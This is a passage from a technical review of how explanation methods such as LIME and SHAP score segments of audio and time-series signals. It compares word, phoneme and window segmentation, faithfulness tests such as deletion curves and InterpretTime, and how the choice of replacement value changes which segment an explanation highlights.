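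A separation model may also lack the right categories. The one Chowdhury and colleagues used always returns vocals, drums, bass, piano and "other", so it produces a piano signal even for a song without a piano and puts guitars and violins together under "other". *Music Source Separation via Stem Discovery* (2026) describes a system that could ease this limit by first identifying the sources in a mix. Sounds outside music pose a harder problem. *AnomSep* (2026), which explains alarms from systems that monitor sound for unusual events, notes that general-purpose separation may not split the unusual sound from the normal background.

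### Words

A single speaker's words come one after another, so an explainer can isolate each word by its start and end times without separating overlapping sounds. In *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2024) used software that transcribes a recording and timestamps each word. Their explainer removes words by replacing their audio with zeros. It either removes one word at a time and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls, or removes several at once and fits LIME's surrogate model.

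The table shows the scores for the voice command "Turn up the bedroom heat". For each command, the model predicts an action, an object and a location.

| Model's answer | Turn | up | the | bedroom | heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action: increase | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Object: heat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Location: bedroom | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.32 |

The expected word has the highest score in each row. For the action, however, "the" scored slightly higher than "Turn". Speakers run words together, so overwriting "the" may also have cut off the end of "up".

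Pastor and colleagues tested the explanations on English and Italian voice commands and on emotional speech. They removed the highest-ranked words and measured how far the probability fell, where a larger fall is better. They also measured the fall when they kept only those words, where a smaller fall is better. The English figures are for the action in each command.

| Test | Explainer | English commands | Italian commands | Emotions |
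|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top words removed | LIME | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| | One word at a time | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| | Random scores | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Only top words kept | LIME | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| | One word at a time | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| | Random scores | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.45 |

Both explainers easily beat random scores. Pastor and colleagues acknowledge that the tests remove parts of the input just as the explainers do. They did not compare words with segments of equal length, so the results do not show that words are better units.

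In a test of whether the explanations make sense to people, all 35 participants preferred them to random scores and rated them on average 3.13 out of 4 for English and 3.37 for Italian. This supports the claim that words are easy to understand, but participants could not have known which words the model used.

Word scores also miss cues that are not tied to any word. Pastor and colleagues measured some of these by altering the pitch, speed, noise or echo of the whole recording. Adding background noise to the English commands lowered the probability of the predicted action by 0.37 on average, and that of the object by 0.43.

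The explainer also leaves out pauses, because the researchers assumed that pauses do not affect classification. This assumption is risky, since an explainer that scores only words could not have found a fault like the digital silence in the replay-spoofing dataset.

The word-by-word method is now part of ferret, a Python toolkit for explanations.

### Phonemes

Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, tested LIME on a system that turns speech into a sequence of phonemes. They used recordings from the TIMIT collection, in which linguists have marked where each phoneme begins and ends, and treated these marks as the correct answers. All 630 speakers in the test read the same sentence.

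For each phoneme in the system's output, the explainer overwrote parts of the recording with zeros and recorded whether the phoneme still appeared in the same place. Wu and colleagues compared three versions:

- **LIME** overwrites phonemes at random anywhere in the sentence.
- **LIME-WS** slides a window along the sentence and overwrites phonemes only inside it. The researchers expected this to help because distant sounds rarely affect how the system recognises a phoneme.
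- **LIME-TS** uses the same sliding window, but replaces the linguists' segments with equal ones of 70 milliseconds. The average phoneme lasted 78 milliseconds.

The table shows how often the correct segment was among the highest-ranked ones.

| | LIME | LIME-WS | LIME-TS | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | 40% | 49% | 86% | 0–3% |
| In the top three | 62% | 76% | 96% | 6–12% |
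| In the top five | 67% | 83% | 97% | 13–16% |

The sliding window alone raised the share of correct first-place rankings from 40 to 49 per cent. The comparison is fair because both versions used the same segments and scoring.

The much larger rise to 86 per cent is harder to interpret. About 40 per cent of the phonemes overlapped more than one of the equal segments, usually two, and Wu and colleagues counted any of those segments as a hit. They suspect that this made high scores easier to reach. Random rankings gained little, rising from 9 to 12 per cent for the top three. But an explainer that usually points to roughly the right place would gain more, because its near misses often land in a segment that overlaps the phoneme. So the test cannot show that equal segments locate the evidence better than phonemes do.

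The linguists' marks also show where a phoneme is, but not which sounds the system used to recognise it. How a phoneme sounds depends on its neighbours, so an explanation that highlights a neighbouring sound could be faithful and still be scored as wrong.

### Phonemes in deepfake detection

Much of the recent work on phonemes concerns detectors of synthetic speech. In *Why Do You Say It Like That?*, Taylor, Panariello and colleagues (2026) scored each moment with Grad-CAM, a method that uses a network's gradients, and then grouped the scores by phoneme instead of switching phonemes on and off. Which phonemes scored highest depended on the method that had produced the fake speech. The scores for pauses also varied with that method, which is further evidence against leaving pauses out.

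Taylor and colleagues warn that the scores may reflect related features, such as the length or pitch of a phoneme, and do not show what caused the decision. Errors in the automatic transcript can also assign a score to the wrong phoneme.

Chhibber, Mishra and Kinnunen (2026), in *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection*, object that explanations made after training depend on the analyst's choice of method. They built phonemes into the detector instead. Its design follows the formula

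P(fake) = Σ wᵢ · P(fake | i)

where the sum runs over the classes of speech sound, P(fake | i) is the probability based on sounds of class i, and wᵢ is that class's weight in the recording. Suppose a recording has only two classes, vowels with a weight of 0.7 and a probability of 0.2, and fricatives such as *s* with a weight of 0.3 and a probability of 0.9. The total is 0.14 + 0.27 = 0.41, and fricatives account for about two thirds of it.

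This breakdown needs no replacement signal, but it is available only for detectors built this way, so it cannot explain an existing black-box model. The detector's acoustic features come from a network that uses the surrounding speech, so the term for one sound may include evidence from neighbouring sounds.

Studies differ on which sounds matter most. Chhibber and colleagues found that stops (such as *t*), fricatives, affricates (such as *ch*) and nasals (such as *m*) were more useful than vowels. Detectors trained separately on each group supported this order. *Phoneme-Level Analysis for Person-of-Interest Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) found that vowels and stops were the most useful and affricates the least.

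The second study compared each recording with a profile of one particular speaker, and vowels may carry more information about who is speaking. Affricates are also less common, so there is less material to compare. The categories may be too broad as well. *Phoneme-Level Deepfake Detection Across Emotional Conditions Using Self-Supervised Embeddings* (2026) cites research in which synthetic diphthongs (vowels that glide from one sound to another) differed clearly from real speech, while synthetic simple vowels were closer to it.

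### Fixed windows with names added later

Researchers explaining black-box audio models still often cut the signal into fixed windows and use nameable units only to interpret the scores. Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *TRACE* for five audio-language models, which answer written questions about recordings. They built ten-second scenes from separate sounds, such as a dog's bark and a slamming door, so they knew when each one occurred. They estimated Shapley values for 20 windows of 500 milliseconds and compared these values with the times of the sounds in the question.

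Between 67 and 73 per cent of each model's wrong answers were "grounded", meaning that the relevant sound received more attribution per second than the clip as a whole. Morais and colleagues conclude that the models often find the right sound but fail to interpret it. Their threshold is low, since an answer counts as grounded even if the relevant sound scores only slightly above the clip's average. They note that the results may depend on the window length and on using silence as the replacement. They had a separate recording of each sound, so they could have used whole sounds as components without risk of leakage.

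*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) adds the names automatically. It scores 100-millisecond segments and keeps only the highest-scoring parts of each recording. Six audio-language models describe what remains, and a text model combines the descriptions into concepts for each class. It then checks how many of the six models independently produced the same concept.

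This approach can find cues that no separation model or transcript would isolate, because nobody has to guess which instruments or words will matter. But the names are less certain. Morais and colleagues cite studies in which audio-language models described sounds that were not there. Agreement among six models guards against an error by one of them, but not against an error they share.

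## Tests of whether the highlighted moments drive the prediction

Different explainers often highlight different moments in the same signal. In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022) applied four explainers to a network that diagnoses heart disorders and got clearly different explanations of the same heart trace. Some disagreement is harmless, because explainers can measure different effects, but a user still needs to know whether the network's answer depended on the highlighted moments.

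### Plausibility, stability and surrogate fit

An explanation can convince its readers, stay the same from run to run and rest on a well-fitted surrogate without being faithful.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can have one without the other because people judge it by the evidence they would have used themselves. For this reason, *RISE* (2018), which introduced the image explainer that FreqRISE is based on, objected to grading explanations against human-drawn regions. Grading against phoneme boundaries in the speech-recognition test has the same limitation.

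A stable explanation can also be wrong. An explainer that always ranked the first segment highest would be stable but usually wrong. Instability is still a warning sign, because if two runs of an explainer on the same input rank the segments in opposite orders, at least one ranking is wrong.

Surrogate fit, which work on LIME often calls fidelity, is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. Researchers usually measure it with R², which is 1 for a perfect fit. The fit is calculated on the perturbed copies, so it depends on how the explainer made them. Even a perfect fit can come with misleading scores. In the leakage example from the previous section, a linear surrogate reproduces all four outputs of the proportional detector exactly, yet it gives the accompaniment a score of 0.16 although the detector ignores instruments. A poor fit also does not prove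 that a ranking is wrong. When two segments matter only in combination, a linear surrogate fits imperfectly but still correctly ranks them equally.

### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* proposed the deletion and insertion tests to replace human judgement. The insertion test begins with the replacement signal alone. Let D(q) be the model's output after the deletion test has replaced a fraction q of the signal, and I(q) the output after the insertion test has restored that fraction. The scores are

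AUDC = ∫₀¹ D(q) dq

AUIC = ∫₀¹ I(q) dq

AUCD = AUIC − AUDC

A lower area under the deletion curve (AUDC) is better, as is a higher area under the insertion curve (AUIC). The table shows both for the additive three-segment example from the first section, in which segment 2 adds 0.6 to the output, segment 3 adds 0.2 and segment 1 adds nothing.

| Ranking | Deletion outputs | Insertion outputs | AUDC | AUIC | AUCD |
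|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 1 (correct) | 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 1, 3, 2 (reversed) | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.40 |

The best possible AUCD is close to 1, but no ranking of this signal can score above 0.40, which could be a mediocre score for another signal. Comparing explainers on the same signals is therefore safer than reading much into a single score.

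*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* computed AUCD with replacement values from an opposite class. The researchers averaged the signals in each class and used the average for which the model gave the original prediction the lowest probability. They ranked time points by the absolute size of their scores, which can penalise a correct explanation. If a segment counts strongly against the prediction, replacing it early raises the model's confidence and makes the deletion curve worse.

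Deletion and insertion can also favour different explainers. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), a study of image explainers, prefers deletion because the altered images stay close to the original at first, whereas insertion starts from a black image. It found that sharply focused explanations did better at deletion and spread-out ones at insertion. For time series, *TimeREISE* (2022) reports opposite results for its insertion and deletion tests. A paper that reports only deletion may therefore name a different best explainer from one that reports only insertion.

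An explainer that finds the decisive moments in half of the signals and misses them in the rest may produce the same average fall in confidence as one that does moderately well on all of them. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) recommends plotting how the fall varies across signals.

### The circularity problem

A deletion test can favour an explainer that uses the same replacement signal as the test, because the test then mainly checks whether the explainer correctly measured the effect of that replacement. It cannot show whether the replacement was a sensible way to remove the segment.

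Suppose a model treats flat stretches in a sensor's readings as a sign of a fault, and labels a three-segment recording "healthy" with a probability of 0.9. Replacing any segment with zeros creates a flat stretch, which lowers the probability to 0.2 regardless of what the segment contained. Replacing more segments leaves it at 0.2. The deletion outputs are therefore 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 for every ranking, so even a random ranking has an AUDC of 0.32, almost as good as the 0.30 for the correct ranking in the previous example.

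If the test uses a different replacement signal from the explainer, it removes the advantage of a shared signal, but the explainer and the test then measure the effects of different changes. If their results disagree, either could be wrong.

Turbé and colleagues describe an earlier attempt at a solution, called ROAR, which removes the highest-ranked parts from both the training and test data, then trains a new model. The altered signals are no longer unusual for the new model, so a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. Turbé and colleagues object that the new model may use different evidence from the original. If a heart trace contains two abnormal beats and ROAR removes the one the original model used, the new model can learn to use the other. Accuracy would then hardly fall, so a faithful explanation would look wrong.

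### InterpretTime

Turbé and colleagues proposed a different solution, InterpretTime, which accustoms the model to the replacement signal before the test:

1. During training, replace random short stretches of the signals with noise. The stretches are between one and seven time points long and cover up to 80 per cent of a signal.
2. After training, explain each prediction and rank the time points with positive scores.
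3. Replace the top 5 per cent of these points with the same kind of noise, then the top 15 per cent, and so on up to 95 and 100 per cent. Record the output each time.
4. Repeat the third step from the bottom of the ranking.

For each altered signal x̄, the method computes the relative fall in the output:

S̃ = [ f(x) − f(x̄) ] / f(x)

For example, a fall from 0.9 to 0.45 gives an S̃ of 0.5. The main score, which later papers call AUCSE, is the area under the curve of S̃ against the fraction of all time points replaced, with the highest-ranked points replaced first. A higher score is better. The curve ends when the points with positive scores run out, so the method extends it horizontally to 100 per cent. This favours explanations that identify a few decisive points.

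A second score also checks the bottom of the ranking, where replacements should have little effect:

F = A_top · (1 − A_bottom) / [ A_top + (1 − A_bottom) ]

A_top is the AUCSE, and A_bottom is the same area when the test starts with the lowest-ranked points. Turbé and colleagues call F a harmonic mean, but their formula lacks the usual factor of 2, so its maximum is 0.5. For example, F is 0.4 when A_top is 0.8 and A_bottom is 0.2.

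They compared six explainers on three datasets and three types of network. Shapley value sampling, which estimates Shapley values from random orders, had or tied for the best AUCSE in eight of the nine combinations. The table shows its scores on heart traces beside those of Kernel SHAP.

| Network | Shapley value sampling | Kernel SHAP | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
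| Convolutional | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Transformer | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Both explainers estimate Shapley values, and both used the average signal as the replacement, so the gap between them comes from how accurately they estimated those values. Kernel SHAP highlighted scattered points in the heart trace, which suggests that it had too few samples for so many time points.

InterpretTime also checks the sizes of the scores. If the replaced points hold 30 per cent of the total positive attribution, replacing them should cause 30 per cent of the total fall in output. None of the six explainers followed this rule. Turbé and colleagues conclude that the scores work as a ranking and not as shares of the prediction. However, accurate scores can also break this rule when the output depends on two segments together, because each segment has half of the attribution but replacing either one causes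 the whole fall.

Training with noise doesn't help with an existing model that was trained without it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* left the noise out because it made classifiers other than neural networks less accurate. Without it, the scores varied unpredictably with the type of replacement, and in one case the best background for SHAP differed between AUCSE and AUCD. In that case, the classifier's accuracy fell and then rose again as the test replaced more of the signal.

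Segments add another difficulty because all the time points in a segment usually share one score, so the test replaces them together. A run of 50 noisy points in an otherwise intact signal is still unusual for a model trained with noise in stretches of up to seven points, even though some of those stretches would have joined to form longer ones.

### Scores that differ by class

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, examined a score that allows for some of the damage done by the replacement itself. The degradation score compares two deletion curves:

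DS = (1/m) · Σ [ Lᵢ − Hᵢ ]

Here m is the number of steps, Lᵢ is the model's output after i steps of replacing the lowest-ranked points first, and Hᵢ is the output after i steps of replacing the highest-ranked points first. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and zero means the ranking made no difference. In the flat-stretch example, every order gives the same curve, so the score is correctly zero.

The score can still be misleading if the replacement signal resembles one of the classes. Suppose a network classifies an all-zero signal as class 0. Replacing parts of a class 0 signal with zeros may then leave the prediction unchanged, even if the explanation is correct. The same replacements may easily change the prediction for a class 1 signal.

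Baer and colleagues looked for such differences in four public datasets, using two networks, five explainers and several replacement signals. They subtracted a penalty for unequal treatment of the classes. For two classes, the adjusted score is

DS_c = DS − ½ · | DS₁ − DS₀ |

where DS is the average over all the signals, and DS₀ and DS₁ are the averages for each class. The table shows the results for one network, InceptionTime. The explainer was feature occlusion, which replaces parts of the input and records the change in output, and the test replaced values with zeros.

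| Dataset | Average score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| FordA | 0.205 | −0.001 |
| FordB | 0.103 | 0.015 |
| Wafer | 0.278 | 0.016 |
| ElectricDevices | 0.269 | 0.162 |

The researchers sampled equal numbers of signals from each class. With two equally large classes, the adjusted score is the score of the lower-scoring class. In FordA, therefore, one class scored about 0.41 and the other about zero, so the average of 0.205 was not close to either score. ElectricDevices has seven classes, and Baer and colleagues warn that averaging over all the pairs may hide differences between them.

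On FordB, the results for class 0 stayed near zero with all six main replacement methods. The researchers suggest that the networks had learned to associate the replacement values with particular classes. A direct check would be to run each network on a signal made entirely of the replacement value and see which class it predicts. The results could also mean that the explainers did worse on class 0.

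To separate these possibilities, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) uses synthetic signals in which the location of the distinguishing pattern is known. Each signal has 150 time points of noise and one pattern at a random position: a raised level, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. The pattern is twice as tall in class 1 as in class 0 in four datasets, and twice as long in the other four.

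They then gave each explanation two scores. The first measured how well the highlighted points matched the pattern's location, with 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect match. The second was the degradation score. The table gives the results for feature occlusion and one network, ResNet, on sine waves of different heights, again with zeros as the replacement.

| Score | Class 0 (low waves) | Class 1 (high waves) |
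|---|---|---|
| Match with the pattern's location | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Degradation score | 0.56 | 0.23 |

The class with the better explanations usually depended on which score was used. Averaged over the networks and explainers, the location score was higher for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, while the degradation score was higher for class 0 in six. Within each dataset and class, the two scores were only weakly correlated, with coefficients from −0.18 to 0.29.

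The location score is an imperfect standard. Baer and colleagues point out that a model may use only part of a pattern, such as the edges of a raised level. In the datasets with patterns of different lengths, part of the evidence for class 0 is that the pattern stops after 30 time points instead of continuing to 60. A faithful explanation could therefore highlight the noise where the pattern would have continued, which the location score would count as wrong. The study shows that the two scores measure different things, but not which one better measures faithfulness.

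### Planted changes to a singing detector

Another way to test an explainer is to alter part of an input so that the model's answer changes, then check whether the explainer finds the altered part. The alteration must be what caused the new answer. *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks* (2019) did this with images, using adversarial perturbations. These are small, deliberately chosen changes that make a network give a wrong answer, although a person would still label the input as before. Of the three explainers it tested, LIME was best at finding the altered region.

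Praher and colleagues applied the idea to audio. They trained a neural network to detect singing in 1.6-second mel-spectrograms, and it misclassified 11.5 per cent of the test data. Their attack repeatedly adjusted a perturbation to push the detector towards the opposite prediction while keeping it small. The attack succeeded for 60.5 per cent of excerpts when they altered the waveform, and for 28.4 per cent when they altered the spectrogram directly.

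For LIME, they divided each spectrogram into five time segments and four frequency bands, giving 20 blocks. They made 8,192 perturbed copies for each explanation, enough to keep the results stable, and filled removed blocks with the average value. Filling them with zeros or the minimum value gave similar results. For each type of attack, they explained up to 20 altered excerpts from each of 16 songs, half of them originally labelled "singing" and half "no singing".

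#### Adding back part of the perturbation

In the main experiment, Praher and colleagues cut each perturbation into the same 20 blocks. They then added only the parts of the perturbation in LIME's three highest-ranked blocks to the original excerpt. If those blocks explained the wrong answer, the detector should make the same mistake. This happened in only 21 to 53 per cent of cases.

They also tried all the blocks that LIME gave a positive weight, and compared them with the same number of blocks where the perturbation was strongest. The table shows how often the detector's prediction changed.

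| Change of answer | Attack on | LIME's top three | All LIME's positive blocks | Same number of strongest blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To "singing" | Waveform | 53% | 86% | 99% |
| To "singing" | Spectrogram | 41% | 91% | 98% |
| To "no singing" | Waveform | 21% | 49% | 74% |
| To "no singing" | Spectrogram | 32% | 44% | 55% |

Choosing the strongest blocks worked better in every row. It also beat LIME for almost any fixed number of blocks. LIME needed nearly all 20 blocks to change the answer in close to 100 per cent of cases.

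The comparison is demanding because picking the strongest blocks requires knowing the perturbation, information LIME does not have. It shows that a good choice of blocks existed, but not that an explainer could have found it. A comparison with three random blocks would have shown how much LIME's ranking helped. Counting changed predictions also hides partial effects. The detector predicts "singing" when its output is above 0.51, so a rise from 0.10 to 0.50 is not counted.

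#### A cause confined to a few blocks

A perturbation spread over the whole spectrogram may have no clear location to find. Praher and colleagues therefore selected excerpts where the strongest one, three or five blocks of the perturbation were enough to change the classifier's prediction. They added only those blocks and ran LIME again.

When only one block was altered, LIME ranked it first in less than half of the excerpts, so a user who trusted its top block would usually have looked in the wrong place. LIME may still have picked up some of the effect, because a random guess would be right only 5 per cent of the time. With three or five altered blocks, LIME rarely found them all.

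In the same experiment, the surrogate's fit was on average only slightly better when LIME found the altered block than when it missed it. The two ranges overlapped heavily, so a user could not have told the right explanations from the wrong ones by their fit.

#### The later study with images

*Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations* (Hoedt, Praher and colleagues, 2022) expanded this work. Its audio results for LIME's top three blocks are the same 41 and 32 per cent as in the earlier spectrogram attack, so they should not count as an independent replication. The paper adds the number of excerpts: 52 with one altered block, 146 with three and 215 with five. The finding about single blocks therefore rests on a small sample.

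The new part of the study tested LIME and 12 gradient-based explainers on five image classifiers. It compared square blocks with regions that follow the image's colours and edges. The table shows how often the perturbation in LIME's top three regions was enough to change the classifier's answer.

| Classifier | Square blocks | Regions that follow the image |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 41% | 69% |
| VGG16 | 28% | 55% |
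| ResNet-50 | 18% | 45% |
| DenseNet161 | 14% | 38% |
| Inception v3 | 15% | 41% |

Part of this improvement comes from the regions' size. Each image had 16 squares but only about 11 of the other regions, so three regions covered more of the image than three squares. However, LIME also did better with the regions when Hoedt and colleagues compared equal percentages of squares and regions. The gradient-based explainers did better with squares. The best way to divide an input may therefore depend on the explainer as well as the input.

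For images, LIME and the other standard explainers did at least as well as choosing the strongest regions, while LIME for audio did worse. But when one region was altered, all 13 explainers missed it in most cases.

### Is the test fair to LIME?

LIME and the test measure the effects of different changes. LIME blanks a whole block, which removes the music along with the perturbation, while the test adds or leaves out only the perturbation.

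Suppose the detector's output for an excerpt is 0.45, below the threshold of 0.51. An attack alters block A and raises the output to 0.65. Block B, which the attack does not change, contains a chord that the detector partly mistakes for a voice.

| Block blanked | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | Singing |
| A, with the perturbation | 0.45 | No singing |
| B, with the chord | 0.30 | No singing |

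LIME ranks B above A. This ranking correctly describes the effect of blanking each block, but it counts as a mistake in the test because the attack changed only A. LIME could even give A a score of zero. If the music in A lowered the output as much as the perturbation raised it, blanking A would remove both effects and leave the output unchanged.

If LIME filled each removed block with the same block from the original excerpt, it would give all the weight to the altered block in the test with one altered block, because replacing any of the other 19 would change nothing. LIME's misses therefore depend on what fills the removed blocks. The three fillings that Praher and colleagues tried all erase the music as well as the perturbation.

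This reply weakens the researchers' conclusion that LIME fails to pick the most relevant parts of the input, because the chord in the example is also relevant, and by one reasonable measure more so. But the reply does not show that LIME was faithful even to the effect of blanking. To show that, the researchers would have had to blank LIME's top blocks and compare the drop in output with the drop from blanking other blocks.

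The reply also doesn't help a user who wants to know why the detector changed its answer. That user needs to find block A, and LIME with an ordinary filling would often highlight other parts of the excerpt instead. In practice, the user doesn't have the original excerpt to use as the filling, because nobody knows an attack took place.

LIME did better with crude changes. Praher and colleagues drew shapes on spectrograms until the detector changed its answer from "no singing" to "singing", and LIME correctly highlighted the drawings in the examples they published. This is limited evidence, because they altered only one excerpt per song and gave no overall success rate. The result still fits the reply, because a bold drawing dominates its block and blanking the block removes little else that matters. audioLIME's success with the planted drum shortcut also fits, since the cause was a whole instrument.

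Many causes that users want to find, such as a faint voice or a keypad tone at the start of a recording, are less prominent than a bold drawing but more prominent than an imperceptible perturbation. Repeating the one-block test with gradually stronger changes would show how prominent a cause must be before LIME can reliably find it.

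## What replaces a removed segment

An explainer must put something in place of each segment it removes, so a segment's score is always relative to its replacement. LIME's ability to find an altered block of a spectrogram therefore depends on how it fills the blocks it removes.

### The options

| Replacement | Assumption | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero means that nothing is there | Zero is an ordinary reading, as on a thermometer |
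| Minimum | The lowest value means that nothing is there | Low values are a sign of one class |
| Mean | A typical value favours no class | The average resembles one class, or no real signal at all |
| Noise | Random values contain no evidence | The model reacts to noise, or real signals are smooth |
| Interpolation | Nothing happened between the segment's end points | The line keeps a rise or fall that the model detects |
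| Real segment from other data | Real values are realistic in any signal | The new segment brings evidence of its own |
| Generated content | A generative model can supply what might plausibly have been there | The generator puts the removed evidence back |

Researchers use the word "mean" for at least three replacements. Suppose a segment has a steady reading of 8, the whole signal averages 5 and the training data averages 3. Replacing the segment with its own mean leaves it unchanged, so this method can only measure the effect of variation within the segment. Using the signal mean lowers the reading to 5, and using the training mean lowers it to 3. Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz (2023), in *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)*, used the segment's own mean, while *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening* used the mean of the excerpt. Skandali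 used the training average at each time point and described the replacement as a design choice that directly affects the explanation.

Interpolation can preserve the pattern it should remove. If a signal jumps from 2 to 8 within a segment, a straight line between the end points still climbs from 2 to 8, only more gradually. A real segment from another recording avoids flat lines and artificial noise, but it may not line up with the surrounding signal at its edges. SHAP explainers often average over many background signals, which reduces the influence of any one of them but requires separate model runs for each.

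### How the replacement moves the highlight

Suppose a model's output is 0.1 times the level of segment 1 plus 0.1 times the level of segment 2. The levels are 2 and 5, so the output is 0.7. For a linear model like this, SHAP and LIME (without its complexity penalty) both give each segment the score

φ = 0.1 · (x − r)

where x is the segment's level and r is the value that replaces it.

| Replacement value | Segment 1 (level 2) | Segment 2 (level 5) | Larger effect |
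|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Segment 2 |
| 2, the signal's minimum | 0 | 0.3 | Segment 2 |
| 3.5, the signal's mean | −0.15 | 0.15 | Neither |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.1 | Segment 1 |

Segment 2 has the larger effect when zeros replace a removed segment, but segment 1 does when fours replace it. Segment 1's score is then negative because its level of 2 lowers the output compared with a level of 4. The switch happens at a replacement value of 3.5, the midpoint between the two segments' levels.

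All of these scores are correct. In each row they add up to the output for the signal minus the output for the replacement alone, for example 0.7 − 0 = 0.7 for zeros and 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1 for fours. A linear surrogate also fits the model perfectly in every case. Changing the replacement can therefore change which moment is highlighted without making the explanation less accurate.

A deletion test would not settle which explanation is better, because it can favour the one made with the same replacement as the test.

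### Why zero is not silence on a standardised spectrogram

In a waveform, a run of zeros is silence. Many neural networks, however, take a spectrogram whose values have gone through two further steps. Software first takes the logarithm of the energy, because loud sounds can have millions of times the energy of quiet ones. It then standardises each frequency band:

s = (log₁₀ E − μ) / σ

Here E is the energy, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of log₁₀ E in that band over the training data. Suppose μ is −2 and σ is 1. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the software also needs a smallest allowed energy, here one ten-millionth.

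| Sound in the band | Energy | Logarithm | Standardised value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical passage | 0.01 | −2 | 0 |
| Quiet passage | 0.0001 | −4 | −2 |
| Silence | 0.0000001 | −7 | −5 |

A standardised value of zero represents the band's average level, so filling the quiet passage with zeros raises its energy a hundredfold, or by 20 decibels. An explainer that fills a whole segment this way inserts a steady sound with the average spectrum of the training recordings. If those recordings contain singing, the average includes the energy of the voices.

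### Five replacements for one singing detector

*Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, which shares three authors with SoundLIME, measured how much this choice matters. It tested SoundLIME on a neural network that detects singing in 1.6-second standardised log mel-spectrograms. It divided each excerpt into ten time segments or ten frequency bands and tried five replacements: zero, the lowest value in the dataset, the lowest value in the excerpt, the excerpt's mean, and random noise.

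They first published the three most influential components for each of eight excerpts. The table shows four of these, with the components numbered 0 to 9 in order of influence.

| Replacement | Time segments, no singing | Time segments, singing | Frequency bands, singing (A) | Frequency bands, singing (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4, 3, 6 | 1, 4, 3 | 2, 4, 8 | 1, 7, 8 |
| Dataset minimum | 4, 1, 5 | 4, 7, 2 | 6, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
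| Excerpt minimum | 1, 3, 5 | 5, 4, 2 | 7, 2, 6 | 1, 2, 6 |
| Excerpt mean | 6, 9, 1 | 5, 7, 8 | 2, 6, 9 | 1, 7, 8 |
| Noise | 1, 0, 9 | 1, 8, 2 | 7, 6, 1 | 5, 7, 1 |

In seven of the eight excerpts, no component appeared in all five explanations. For the first singing excerpt in the table, the explanation that used zeros as the replacement shared no components with the one that used the excerpt's mean.

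Counting the shared components over all eight excerpts shows which replacements behave alike. Two random sets of three would share 0.9 components on average.

| Replacements compared | Average shared, out of three |
|---|---|
| Dataset minimum and excerpt minimum | 1.88 |
| Zero and excerpt mean | 1.63 |
| Zero and excerpt minimum | 0.75 |
| Zero and noise | 0.63 |

Explanations made with zeros agreed with those made with the minimum or noise no more often than random sets would. The researchers had grouped zero with the two minimums as a near-silent replacement, though they note later in the paper that zeros can make the quieter parts of a log spectrogram louder. In these examples, zero behaved like the mean, as expected given the standardisation.

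Eight excerpts are too few for a general conclusion, so the researchers repeated the comparison on 800 excerpts from one music collection and 1,000 from another. They left out the dataset minimum because its explanations often changed when they ran SoundLIME again on the same excerpt. The other replacements had given stable enough explanations with 70,000 perturbed copies per explanation. The mean again gave the explanations closest to those made with zeros, and explanations made with noise often shared no component with those made with zeros.

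Counting shared components can exaggerate a disagreement. If the third and fourth components have almost equal scores, a trivial change can swap them, and this affects the count as much as a swap between the strongest and the weakest. A correlation between the full sets of ten scores would have distinguished small changes from large ones.

### Planting the singing

A change in the highlighted moments does not show which replacement gives the better explanation. To find out, the researchers built excerpts in which they knew where the singing was. They used 50 songs with separate recordings of the voice and the accompaniment:

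1. Take an excerpt of accompaniment and the matching excerpt of the voice.
2. Divide both into ten time segments.
3. Pick three segments at random and replace the accompaniment there with the voice.
4. Keep the excerpt if the network correctly detects singing.

This produced 2,000 excerpts, of which 656 passed the last step. SoundLIME then picked the three segments that contributed most to the "singing" answer. The chance levels are for picking three of ten segments at random.

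| Replacement | All three sung segments found | At least two found |
|---|---|---|
| Excerpt mean | about 34% | 83.7% |
| Zero | 23.9% | 80.8% |
| Noise | 18.4% | 80.0% |
| Excerpt minimum | 7.2% | 62.7% |
| Chance | 0.8% | 18.3% |

Every replacement did far better than chance. SoundLIME found all three segments almost five times as often with the mean as with the minimum. It found at least two nearly equally often with the mean, zero and noise. In the earlier comparison, the explanations made with zeros and with noise often had no segments in common. They could still do about equally well at finding at least two if they contained different pairs of sung segments, or the same pair but a different third segment.

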